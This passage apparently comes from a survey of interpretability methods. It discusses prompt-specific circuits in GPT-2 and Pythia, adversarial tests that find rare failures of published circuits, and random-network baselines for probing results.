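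Prompts for a single task can also fall into groups. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task, using 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct name comes first in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and second in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The circuits for the smallest GPT-2 split cleanly into two clusters by name order. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which followed the wording.

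The two GPT-2 clusters shared many components, including head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output. But the signals that determined where this head attended pointed in partly opposite directions in the two clusters. The signal seemed to mark the second item in a pair when the right name came second, whereas the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure when the right name came first. A language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Averaging over both orders would correctly show that the head is important but hide the fact that it finds the name in two ways.

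Wu and colleagues found the same kind of grouping for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2. They computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, and a UMAP plot of the circuits showed two clusters. Overlaps calculated without the plot confirmed the clusters, as circuits overlapped substantially within each group of sentence templates and hardly at all between the groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that averaging over templates to find "the" circuit for a task rests on a false assumption. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, they doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for it.

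The overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts is compatible with this, because it compares circuits averaged over whole datasets. Two datasets with a similar mixture of templates could give similar averages even if each template had its own circuit. An averaged circuit can therefore be stable without describing what the model does on any one prompt. It is also unclear whether all the groups reflect different mechanisms, because neither study of prompt groups reports testing whether a circuit from one group works on the others, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

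### Inputs on which a published circuit fails

A good average can also hide a few serious failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits, each on a million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. For each pair, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two are identical.

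| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst cases for the indirect-object circuit were ordinary sentences in which someone gives a "kiss" or a "necklace". According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts, though they did not identify those parts. The dataset contained only eight objects, so objects it left out could cause failures too. The greater-than circuit performed much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

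The test was harsher than the original evaluations because the corrupted sentence could have a different object and place, whereas the original pairs differed only in the names. This may be one reason even the mean divergences are high.

Wu and colleagues argue that some apparent failures on individual inputs are harmless. A common score divides the circuit's change in output by the full model's change, so it can become extreme when the model's output barely changes. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the ratio is 5, but if they change by 0.80 and 0.84, the ratio is 1.05, even though the difference is 0.04 in both cases. This objection to the ratio is fair, but it does not explain the failures with romantic objects, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not divide by the size of the model's response.

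Testing more inputs helps researchers find rare failures if they report more than the mean. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that it takes 1,049 random input pairs to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, and 31,236 to put one on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. Both limits apply only to the kinds of input in the sample.

### Baselines from random networks

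Even a result that is precise and holds in every subgroup may have nothing to do with what the model learned. The random-direction control for BERT's neurons tested whether neurons were special within a trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns its comparison with randomised networks into a test of whether training made any difference. Researchers repeat the analysis on $B$ such networks and count how many score at least as well as the trained one:

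$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks does as well, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three of 100 do, it is 4/101, or about 0.040. Using more inputs cannot replace this comparison. If a probe reaches 60% accuracy on a random network where guessing gives 50%, a larger sample only makes it more certain that the probe beats guessing.

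The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each:

| Probe | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Better in every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Better than always guessing the most common label | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Much better | Significantly better by the final layers |

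BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result, because the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers and a test can miss a real difference. The comparison with random networks isolates what training added. Part-of-speech information may also be present in all the layers, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

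For the place names, the random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. The model therefore seems to build up information about location, but much of the probe's success comes from the embeddings.

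Beating a random network is a low standard, because it shows that training contributed to a result but not that the researcher's explanation is correct. Other controls are narrower. For example, randomising a single layer tests whether the result depends on what that layer learned.

### What a single case can establish

One input is enough to show that something occurs. For a fixed input and a fixed corrupted version of it, a researcher can compute a component's effect without sampling error. This can be the right analysis for explaining why a model made a particular mistake. But it requires an intervention such as patching, not just an attention map.

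A single case can also disprove a universal claim. For the line-width head, one failed year would have refuted the rule about years. One sentence about a necklace can refute the claim that the indirect-object circuit always behaves like the full model, but not the weaker claim that it usually does.

A single case can also suggest a hypothesis, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its statistical requirements. Leavitt and Morcos call for falsifiable hypotheses. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's mechanisms should be reproducible and should predict behaviour on new inputs.

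Lee and colleagues also give an example in which the choice of inputs matters more than their number. Suppose a neuron makes a translation model choose masculine words in Spanish, and in the available data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be responding to doctors, which would suggest the model is biased, or to men, which would not. Testing more sentences of the same kind would not show which it responds to, but testing one about a male nurse could.
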